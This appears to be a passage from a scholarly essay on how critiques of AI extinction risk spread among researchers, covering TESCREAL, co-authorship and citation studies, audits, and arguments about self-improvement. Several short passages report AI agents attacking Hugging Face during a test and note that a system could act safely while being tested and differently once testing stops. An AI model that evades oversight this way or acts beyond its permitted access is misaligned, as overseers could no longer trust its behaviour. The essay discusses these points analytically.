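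Jaiswal's summary contains an objection along these lines. Hunger and war persist because ending them takes cooperation and political change, not because nobody is clever enough. If so, perhaps intelligence wouldn't get a superintelligent system very far either. This is a reason to doubt the loss-of-control argument, regardless of who first made that argument. The objection is weaker against scenarios that need little cooperation, such as releasing a pathogen.

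### Does the ideology produce the fear?

To dismiss extinction risk because of this history, critics need to show that people in these movements would fear extinction whether or not they had good reason. Torres's own account counts against this. At the Truthdig event, Torres described two camps within the bundle, "accelerationists" and "doomers", and said they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both to common origins, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's remark that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". If people with the same background and hopes disagree this much about the danger, their background doesn't explain why some of them fear it.

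According to Torres, Yudkowsky became more anxious about the singularity in the early 2000s, when he began to think it might destroy humanity instead of bringing the paradise the movement predicted. He remained in the movement after his view changed.

Gebru and Torres can reply that their theory covers this, because the bundle resembles a religion with both a paradise and an apocalypse, and we should expect its members to believe in either. But a theory that fits optimists and pessimists equally well doesn't show which of them reached their view by reasoning. It better explains why both groups assume that AGI is possible and will matter more than almost anything else. That assumption can be partly tested by measuring what the systems can do.

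The theory has most trouble explaining why people outside the seven movements fear extinction from AI. Gebru said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not belonged to these movements, and that Bengio's change of mind had puzzled people who knew him. She blamed a conversation with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and noted that Bengio's brother, who was once her manager, held the opposite view. To explain Hinton's views, she pointed to his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. She called the fear of extinction a "secular religion" and wondered whether scientists were drawn to it because they wanted to feel important.

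She may be right about how Bengio came to worry, but a belief picked up in conversation can still be true. His signature adds a good deal to Tegmark's if he judged Tegmark's reasons as an expert on the technology, but little if he simply trusted him. Torres remembered that members of the community had struggled for years to get Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously, so their eventual change of mind is better evidence than the agreement of someone who had always believed.

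The worry is also older than the movement. In 1960, nearly thirty years before the Extropy Institute existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might carry out the purpose we gave it when we really wanted something else, and that we might be unable to intervene in time. Today's researchers may still have got their concern from LessWrong rather than Wiener, but people who had never heard of the seven movements could think of the problem.

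### One ideology or many?

The writer Ozy Brennan attacks the idea of a bundle more directly in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he thinks it will kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. They share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Republicans and Democrats also share many assumptions, and nobody would say that the two parties have one ideology.

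Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Gebru and Torres could take this as most of what they need, because anyone who rejects those shared assumptions will see the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen as minor. But that disagreement is the important one for someone trying to estimate the danger, and a label that covers both men can't help settle it.

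Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes the ordinary methods of moral philosophy for signs of fanaticism. Torres objects to thought experiments such as Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be better for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginable number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that philosophers have always discussed repugnant cases, and that Torres gives little evidence that anyone has acted on these. But effective altruists do act on philosophical conclusions more than most people, as Brennan admits, so it's reasonable to watch what they do. Torres fears a repeat of the twentieth century, when some utopian movements decided that paradise justified violence. That is a reason to limit the power of such movements, whether or not they are right about AI.

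Brennan's most important point is that the real dispute is factual. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within thirty years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". A critic can reply that with so little data, people's general outlook affects what seems plausible to them, so the factual judgements aren't as separate from the philosophy as Brennan suggests. This applies to everyone, including the critics, so we should look for evidence that people with different outlooks can agree on, such as how systems behave in tests.

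The charge that critics treat their opponents as too alike has also come from within AI ethics. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), an AIES conference paper, warns that sceptics of AGI, among whom it mentions Gebru and Torres, may treat their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". The paper is also critical of AGI, and argues that every definition of it depends on choices about what is worth valuing. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into a million dollars within months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, wanted a machine that could enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee.

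Only some of this variety fits the argument about eugenics. Psychologists use *g* for a supposed general factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, and critics have long argued that such tests are biased against disabled people and ethnic minorities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that some AI researchers have borrowed *g* and look for an equivalent in machines. Those researchers have inherited a concept with the history that Gebru and Torres describe. But Bostrom, whom Gebru and Torres discuss at length, denies that a superintelligence would need "general" intelligence. He cares about whether a system can get results, and the loss-of-control argument requires only that, so it doesn't depend on *g* or any theory of IQ.

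In defence of Gebru and Torres, people who disagree about definitions may still go to the same conferences and take money from the same donors. Gebru and Torres also use the lack of an agreed definition as evidence for a separate argument about engineering.

### Systems that nobody can test

Engineers test a bridge for the loads it will carry, and doctors test a medicine for the illness it is supposed to treat. Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do any task in any circumstances has no defined purpose or operating conditions, so nobody can design a test that would show it to be safe. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 to summarise academic papers, solve mathematics problems and do much else. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, including about eating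 crushed glass. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead of AGI.

This argument doesn't depend on the history of Galton's eugenics or Thiel's funding, so a person who thinks the account of eugenics is unfair to effective altruists can still accept it.

This argument needs some qualification. Companies can and do test general systems for particular dangers, such as whether they can find security holes or help someone make a weapon, without listing everything the systems might be used for. People also use general-purpose computers safely without testing every program that could run on them. But testers look only for dangers they have thought of, and a test can go wrong, as one did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

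Some people who take extinction risk seriously make a similar argument. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others call for governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They describe a worse problem than a missing definition. A system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well until they stop, and a test realistic enough to fool it might give it a real opportunity to do harm.

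The engineering argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction by AI is very improbable, because if no test can show that a system is safe, no test can show that it won't cause a catastrophe. A critic can still say that AGI will never exist, but that needs a separate argument. The engineering argument is stronger when Gebru and Torres apply it to the systems companies are already building, which they call "unscoped" because nobody has set limits on what they are for.

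Their recommendation could be hard to enforce. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce the moratorium that Torres wants without threatening military force. A broad move to defined tools would face a milder version of the same problem, because any company that kept building general systems might gain an advantage over the others. Governments could respond with liability laws or licences, as they already do for medicines and aircraft, but they would need to agree across borders.

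Narrowly defined tools can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers used a drug-discovery program built partly to avoid toxic compounds to produce designs for chemical weapons. They only had to reward it for toxicity instead of penalising it.

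## How the three critiques spread among scholars

The critiques of hype, longtermism and Silicon Valley ideology began separately. Barbrook and Cameron described the Californian Ideology in a 1995 essay about the internet's promoters. Bender and Koller published the octopus story in 2020 as a contribution to linguistics. In 2021, Vinsel coined "criti-hype" out of impatience with his own profession, Torres attacked longtermism as a former believer, and Cremer and Kemp attacked it from inside two institutes that studied existential risk. None of these arguments depends on the others. By the spring of 2023, though, newspaper readers could find versions of all three critiques in one short statement by four people, and scholars who wrote about AI afterwards could take all three from there.

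### The people who connect them

Timnit Gebru is the main link between the critiques. She co-wrote the best-known text on hype, "Stochastic Parrots" (2021, with Bender and two others), and the best-known text on ideology, "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024, with Torres). She was already writing publicly about ideology by 30 November 2022, when *Wired* published her essay "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", a few weeks after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed.

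Several of the others work together. Hanna directs research at DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, and the podcast publisher New Books Network describes Bender as a member too. Bender and Hanna present a podcast together and wrote *The AI Con*, which Gebru praised on its cover. Vinsel has interviewed Bender for his own podcast, *Peoples & Things*, about what they both regard as an AI bubble. Gebru and Torres spoke at the same public event in 2023, a year before their paper came out. Gebru and Torres quote Cremer, but neither she nor Kemp seems to have worked with the group.

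Scholars who write together haven't necessarily copied one another. Bender had published her argument about form and meaning, and Torres the case against longtermism, before either wrote a paper with Gebru. Scholars are more likely to borrow a view when it falls outside their own field. Bender, a linguist, has special authority on whether a machine can learn meaning from text, but none on the moral philosophy of Greaves and MacAskill. If she signs a statement against both hype and longtermism, she does so as an expert on hype but as an informed reader on longtermism. Geoffrey Hinton's expertise in neural networks likewise doesn't extend to how governments would respond to a dangerous machine.

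### The reply to the pause letter

The critiques came together most visibly on 31 March 2023, when DAIR published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written "Stochastic Parrots". They made the critique of hype when they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations. They also called the institute longtermist and described the future it hoped for, in which people become enhanced posthumans, settle space and create trillions of digital people. This description summarised three of the seven movements that "The TESCREAL bundle" covered a year later.

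DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* focuses instead on present harms, which, according to its introduction, "follow from the acts of people and corporations". It combines three critiques into one story, in which an ideology makes people imagine powerful machines, fear of those machines makes the companies that build them look impressive, and the public forgets the workers and the people whom the software misjudges. A reader convinced by the story would accept all three critiques at once. But the statement was short and had little room for evidence, so its persuasiveness depended largely on who its four signatories were.

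The press then repeated this judgement. Reuters quoted Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* used the word "fearmongering" in its headline and printed the sentence it came from. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also reported the reply, and added that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The three outlets have very different audiences, and someone who read all three reports might think that critics everywhere were saying the same thing, although the judgement came from a single statement by four people.

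Reporters also made the four critics look more alike and less independent of each other than they were. A news story of that week, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, presented all four as former Google employees who had been pushed out over a paper and now worked together at DAIR. Only Gebru and Mitchell had worked at Google, and by then Mitchell was at Hugging Face.

### Lectures, podcasts and institutes

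Since 2023 the critiques have also reached scholars through talks and podcasts. In *ChatGP-why*, a conference talk given that September, Bender (2023) covered the history of language models, the difference between form and meaning, "Stochastic Parrots", and finally regulation and ways of combating hype. The outline on her slides doesn't mention extinction, but a listener could still conclude that a program with no grasp of meaning can't threaten anyone. The podcast she presents with Hanna makes that argument explicitly, most fully in the May 2026 episode about the Sanders panel.

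Teaching probably spreads the critiques as well, but the evidence is thin. Bender directs a master's programme in computational linguistics and Vinsel teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, so both influence people who will go on to teach others. Their positions don't show what is on the reading lists, though. Influence through teaching is also hard to trace in footnotes, because scholars rarely cite lectures they heard as students.

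AI Now and AlgorithmWatch carry the arguments to officials, in policy papers with notes that a reader can check.

These routes may also affect which opinions people hear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that confrontation through hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media crowds out mixed or uncertain positions. If they're right, a scholar who thinks extinction unlikely but worth studying will be less visible than one who calls it nonsense, and the critics will seem more united than they are. Online forums can also make moderate views less visible among people who fear extinction, since a post that puts the risk at 3 per cent is less exciting than one that puts it at 90 per cent.

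### Common causes in careers and training

Scholars may also agree because they have had similar experiences. The best-known example is Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, after managers objected to the draft of "Stochastic Parrots". She says the company fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Mitchell, who had overseen Google's research on ethical AI, lost her job a few months later, and Hanna later left the company for DAIR. Researchers elsewhere saw a company that advertised its commitment to ethics come into conflict with the people it had hired to work on ethics.

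Such an experience gives a person reason to distrust what AI companies say, including about extinction. Hundreds of researchers could have come to distrust them separately, without reading one another's work, and their distrust would still have a single origin. This would help explain why claim (d), that talk of extinction serves companies or an ideology, is so common among the critics.

Bad experiences with employers are a poor explanation of claim (a), that extinction by AI is very improbable. A researcher who thinks a company reckless and dishonest might conclude that its warnings are advertising, or that it is about to build something it can't control. Hinton, after leaving Google, and Jacob Coxon, after leaving Anthropic, warned about losing control. The explanation also doesn't fit every critic. Bender and Koller's paper came out before Gebru left Google, and Torres's quarrel was with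 longtermists rather than an employer.

Scholars' training is another possible common cause. Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for a social arrangement that reproduces old inequalities.

Scholars' habits of thought affect how they interpret warnings of AI extinction. Someone who has learnt to ask whose interests a technology serves will ask the same of the warning, while someone who has spent years studying badly specified objectives will see, perhaps too readily, how one could lead to catastrophe. Each group notices things the other misses, but scholars who share a habit are likely to overlook the same things.

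### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to measure the distance between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the largest meetings on machine learning. They selected papers containing at least one of 114 terms typical of safety research or 102 typical of ethics research, and had a language model check whether each was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then set aside authors with only one paper, linked any two of the rest who had written a paper together, and counted how many links joined authors in the same field.

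Of the co-authorship links among safety and ethics researchers, 83.1 per cent were between people in the same camp. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, only about half would have been. Within-camp links made up 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps lowers each camp's percentage but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between the camps, the two percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links were within a camp.

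This arithmetic works only if there are two groups, but Roytburg and Miller had three, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a camp. They describe the links as joining people "exclusively focused" on one subject, which suggests that they left the mixed authors out. In that case, the 83.1 per cent figure applies to fewer than half of the 4,564.

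Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one camp to the other. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having many co-authors. They have better evidence that the camps are far apart. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each camp were within five co-authorship links of each other, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

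The study leaves out much of the critics' writing. It covers conference papers, so it includes "Stochastic Parrots" but not Torres's essays, "The TESCREAL bundle", *The AI Con* or the reply to the pause letter. It also sorts people by subject, so an ethics researcher who takes extinction seriously is grouped with one who ridicules it. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they think citations are a noisy sign of influence. They say their results show social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange.

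The results still bear indirectly on independence. If ethics researchers mostly write with one another, few have a colleague who would point out a mistake in their account of the case for extinction risk. Safety researchers are slightly more likely to write with one another, so their mistakes about the critics may last just as long.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of the 3,550 papers in their study instead of the people who wrote them. A program converted each paper's title and abstract into a series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and they used these to measure how close the two fields were in each year. One of them also classified every paper by the dangers it discussed and the remedies it proposed, working in random order so that fatigue or habit wouldn't favour either field.

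Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the fields moving closer together, mostly because safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper. This change may be real, since safety researchers now test chatbots that millions of people use, which brings them nearer to the problems that ethics researchers have always studied. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that abstracts may sound more alike because researchers now write them with AI tools.

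Their result doesn't contradict Roytburg and Miller's, since two groups can study similar problems without working together. But neither study shows where scholars got their arguments. Suppose a sociologist in Berlin and a lawyer in Toronto both dismissed extinction risk after reading the same essay by Torres. If they never wrote a paper together, Roytburg and Miller's map would not link them. If one wrote about policing and the other about copyright, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's program would treat their abstracts as unrelated. But two frequent co-authors might have formed their opinions about extinction years before they met.

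Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues have described how belief in AI extinction risk spreads through forums, prizes and career advice. Nobody seems to have done the same for disbelief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community, but that equivalent work on AI ethics is lacking. People who suspect the critics of copying one another therefore have less evidence than the critics have about how belief spreads in AI safety.

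### What four later texts cite

A text's notes are a more direct sign of where its arguments came from, and four later texts with full notes can be checked this way. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a paper for a conference on computing and the arts, Grba (2025) calls speculation about advanced AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". The AI Now Institute's 2025 report treats AGI as a myth that helps the industry. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but focus on problems that are already visible rather than on extinction. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) finds the warnings more interesting as expressions of anxiety than as a basis for policy.

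In the table, a text counts as citing a critique if its notes cite someone who made that critique prominent. These people are Bender, Hanna and Vinsel for hype; Torres, and Cremer and Kemp, for longtermism; and Gebru, Torres, Turner, and Barbrook and Cameron for Silicon Valley ideology. The four texts are hand-picked, so the table illustrates patterns but doesn't estimate how common they are.

| Text | Hype | Longtermism | Silicon Valley ideology | An argument of its own |
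|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grba | No | Yes: Cremer and Kemp, Torres | Yes: Gebru, Torres | Science fiction and religious longing shape what engineers expect of AI |
| AI Now Institute | Yes: Bender | No | No | The promise of AGI keeps investment flowing and excuses governments from acting |
| Müller and Spielkamp | No | No | No | Longtermist calculations leave no room for human rights |
| Thelot | No | No | No | Warnings about AI follow the plot of religious prophecies |

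Grba depends most on the shared sources, and his case against longtermism is mostly borrowed. He cites *Democratising Risk* about a dozen times and takes from it the account of techno-utopian thinking, the objection to expected value and the worry about surveillance. His discussion of science fiction draws on other writers. His argument about AI itself is more his own but weaker. He says software pursuing a fixed goal would have no reason to form the idea of domination, but the loss-of-control argument doesn't require a system to have that idea.

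Müller and Spielkamp criticise Greaves and MacAskill's paper directly, and cite the philosopher Robert Nozick to support their point about rights. They also gathered some evidence themselves, though it is slight. They looked once through the vacancies that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising in late August 2025, and thought they saw many posts for work on speculative dangers and few for work on effects on society.

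Thelot cites none of the critics and starts from scholarship on religion, including Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI". The essay divides prophecies of the end of the world into six stages, from a corrupt world through prophecy, suffering and mortal danger to rescue and paradise, and finds each stage in what people say about AI. It also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. The comparison is suggestive, but such a list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

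In their notes, three of the four texts also cite Narayanan and Kapoor, a shared source that the usual account of the critics would miss. Grba uses their book *AI Snake Oil*, Müller and Spielkamp use their essay on unreliable probabilities, and AI Now's researchers use an article in which they argue that AGI is not a milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor are at Princeton and do not belong to DAIR. Someone who counted only references to Gebru, Torres and Bender would therefore class Müller and Spielkamp as independent, though their doubts about probability come partly from Narayanan and Kapoor.

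### What footnotes miss

A writer who cites no source may still have drawn on other people's work. Thelot says that people who hope for superintelligence worry about "dysgenic pressures", a phrase Bostrom used in 2002 for the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than others. Torres and other critics have since quoted the phrase against him. Thelot gives no source for it, and may have found it in Bostrom, in one of his critics, or in conversation.

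Arguments also spread at second hand. Müller and Spielkamp don't cite Torres, but they cite a *Guardian* column of December 2022 by John Naughton, whose headline calls longtermism "a dangerous creed". A year earlier, Torres had called it perhaps "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world", and the week before the column, Gebru had written of a "dangerous brand" of AI safety. The reply to the pause letter later used the phrase "a dangerous ideology". "Dangerous" is a common word, especially in headlines, so the similar phrases could mean that one writer influenced the next, or only that they were all alarmed by the same thing.

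A citation can also wrongly suggest that a paper persuaded the scholars who cite it. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as a criticism of the longtermist philosophy behind much of AI safety, and cite "Stochastic Parrots" as their source, but that paper doesn't discuss longtermism. Two of its authors had become well known for attacking longtermism by the time Roytburg and Miller wrote, which may be why the later argument was credited to the earlier, more famous paper.

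Some critics have also read widely themselves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, in the journal *AI and Ethics*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative models of growth and calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They also found that few authors considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. They want researchers to study how AI is built into society before imagining the worst it could do. Their review adds evidence that readers could not get from Gebru or Torres. But because AI safety researchers publish so much on their own websites, a sample of peer-reviewed papers may leave out much of the best work on the danger, along with much of the worst.

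### How a citation study could settle more

To study properly how the critiques spread, researchers would list all the texts in which scholars rejected or set aside extinction risk, say from 2016 onwards, and draw a random sample. The list would need to include essays, books and podcasts, since scholars made much of the argument there. Two people would independently read each sampled text and record which of the four claims it made. They would record each claim separately because a scholar may have borrowed one and reached another through her own reasoning.

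The readers would also record the purpose of each citation. An author may cite "Stochastic Parrots" because she relies on it, because she disagrees with it, or because referees expect to see it. Only the first reason is a sign of borrowing, and even then she may have already held the opinion and looked for support. Dates help here, since a view she published in 2015 can't have come from a 2021 paper.

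The study would also need a comparison group, because Bender, Gebru and Torres are among the most cited people in AI ethics. Suppose 60 of 100 texts that dismissed extinction risk cited at least one of them. If 50 of 100 similar texts that never mentioned extinction did too, most of the 60 citations would reflect how often the field cites them anyway, and only the difference of ten would need explaining.

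Interviews could fill some of the gaps in the citation record. Researchers could ask critics when they first doubted the danger, what they had read by then and whether anything has since changed their minds. People remember such things imperfectly, and few like to admit that they got an opinion from an informal source such as a podcast, so researchers would need to check the answers against what the critics published at the time.

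The researchers should also put these questions to people who fear extinction, replacing Bender, Gebru and Torres with Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky. Otherwise we could conclude little from a finding that, say, half of the critics relied on a few texts, because the share among their opponents might be higher.

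## Rejections that rest on other grounds

A scholar can doubt that AI will kill everyone without having read Gebru, Torres or Bender. She may have tested AI products and seen them fail, studied earlier technologies that fell short of their promoters' claims, or found a weak step in the argument for runaway self-improvement. Such scepticism adds evidence if it is separate from the three critiques and bears on extinction rather than a related question.

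### Audits of systems in use

An audit tests a system that companies or authorities already use. The best known in AI ethics is "Gender Shades" (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They suspected that the usual test photographs showed too few dark-skinned people, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

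In "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors complained that people debate whether AI products are fair while assuming the products work. They sorted known failures by cause. Some products attempt the impossible, such as spotting criminals from their faces, while others have design faults, break down in conditions their makers didn't foresee, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed.

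Many of these authors work with the critics. Gebru co-wrote "Gender Shades", and Raji has published with Bender and Hanna. But other people can repeat an audit, so these ties matter much less than they would for an opinion. Researchers outside the group have found similar faults. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a program used to choose patients for extra care in American hospitals favoured white patients over equally sick black ones, because it predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were.

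Audits are strong evidence for claim (c), that present harms deserve more attention than extinction, because they show that those harms exist and how large they are. They also show that sellers exaggerate. But they provide little evidence for or against (a), that extinction is very improbable. Auditors look for failures, so a long list of failures doesn't show how often AI succeeds, and a face classifier from 2018 is a poor guide to what an agent can do in 2026.

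### Studies of technological promises

Sociologists were studying promises about new technology long before ChatGPT. Their field, the "sociology of expectations", has been active for over twenty years, according to *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec 2025), a post for an STS society. Its researchers have found that a promise attracts money and recruits, and puts pressure on rivals to keep up, before anyone knows whether it is true. Michalec, who studies digital infrastructure at Bristol, adds that promoters escape old criticisms by renaming their products. For example, similar plans for filling cities with sensors have appeared as "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins".

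This tradition is largely separate from DAIR. Michalec and Jascha Bareis, who co-wrote the review of 81 papers on existential risk, belong to a group called hype studies, which grew out of an STS conference in 2024. Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", comes from the same wider field. In a post republished by NEPC, the education researcher Neil Selwyn takes Vinsel's advice to study existing harms and applies it to schools. He says that academics, himself included, are tempted to condemn emotion-detecting cameras that hardly any school has bought. Selwyn took the principle from Vinsel, but he knows from his own work what schools use.

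The sociology of expectations supports (d), that talk of extinction serves companies or an ideology, by explaining how a frightening forecast could bring in money. But the explanation applies equally to forecasts that come true. In 1939 physicists warned the American government that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first. The warning attracted money and recruits and started a race that produced a working bomb.

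The anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes a different complaint in her 2023 commentary "The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI". She argues that public disputes about AI strengthen the belief that AI is a single thing, even when the participants are hostile to it. She wants researchers to describe particular techniques, where people use them and whom they affect. Bender and Hanna's objection to the label "AI" is similar, but Suchman didn't need to learn her scepticism from them, because in 1987 she had already published a study of people struggling with a photocopier whose "intelligent" help system misread what they were doing.

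Suchman's argument is mostly about how to study the subject, and comes closest to (c) and (d). It can't establish (a), since a vague word may cover something dangerous, as "chemical" covers both table salt and nerve gas. Suchman has campaigned against autonomous weapons with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey helped to found.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport distinguishes the agents behind the hacking incidents of 2026 from the coding assistants that millions of programmers use. He says the dangerous agents had hacking tools, a language model with its safeguards removed and few checks on their actions, and ran for long periods without supervision. He wants companies to stop developing agents of that type. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent,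 because their abilities are so uneven. This adds separate evidence for (a), on technical grounds. His support for (d) partly repeats the critique of ideology, because when he guesses at the companies' motives, he borrows the idea of a Silicon Valley ideology of "technological salvation" from the writer Adam Becker.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against treating AI as a coming superintelligence draws mainly on economic history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish new methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from the slow changes in people's habits needed to use those products. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came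 only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

They think dangerous uses of AI will also face delays. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car can't safely learn by crashing.

On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but deny that this must make it powerful, since people decide what it may access. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly hope to give it the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that this kind of control doesn't seem especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

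They call all this the "median outcome" and give no probabilities. Engineers study plane crashes even though the median flight lands safely. Their essay therefore supports (c) and fits their earlier argument for (b), that nobody can estimate the risk, but it supports (a) only if their confidence in control is justified. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them.

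Narayanan and Kapoor share some ideas with the critics. Like Barbrook and Cameron, they reject technological determinism, and their first footnote cites Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues on the AI safety community. But their evidence about electricity comes from the economic historian Paul David, and they also run their own tests of AI agents. Some critics don't want them as allies. Watters (2026) objects to their label for AI in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

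The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks superintelligence may come soon, disputes most of the argument. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues there deny, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that controlling AI is enough without giving it the right goals, and that anyone can set aside a class of risks as "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the two sides misunderstand each other because they start from different pictures of how technology affects society.

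The attack on Hugging Face is a more concrete problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in their guide that AI's risks arise from deployment, not development. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before the company had sold them to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent hacking tools and a way onto the internet amounts to deployment. That is reasonable, but it means deployment can begin inside a laboratory, where customers, insurers and most regulators cannot slow it down.

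In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong a year later, repeats several of the AI Futures Project's objections with newer evidence. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation doesn't show that anyone acted against their interests. The result still makes their prediction about persuasion look less likely to hold.

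Their position has changed on one important point. In 2025 they said that researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because the obstacles lie outside the AI systems themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would put everyone out of work overnight, but he now thinks people should take self-improvement seriously.

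### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, argued against the hypothesis that AI would quickly become far more intelligent than humans by improving itself. He circulated his paper, "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", in 2022 and later published it in *Philosophical Studies*.

A simple equation shows what is in dispute. Let *I* be a system's intelligence, on whatever scale one likes, and suppose that it improves at the rate

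d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*ᵏ.

The number *k* measures how much a system's intelligence helps it become more intelligent. Suppose *I* and *c* both start at 1 and time is measured in years. If *k* is 2, intelligence becomes infinite after one year, which in practice means it grows until something else stops it. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential and intelligence reaches about 22,000 after ten years. If *k* is ½, it reaches only 36 in the same time. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires *k* to stay at 1 or above for a long time.

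Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process with many steps can go only as fast as its slowest step, so faster programming is of limited use if experiments still take months. Physics limits how small and fast chips can be, and huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Thorstad also argues that an explosion is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and he finds David Chalmers's and Nick Bostrom's arguments for it insufficient.

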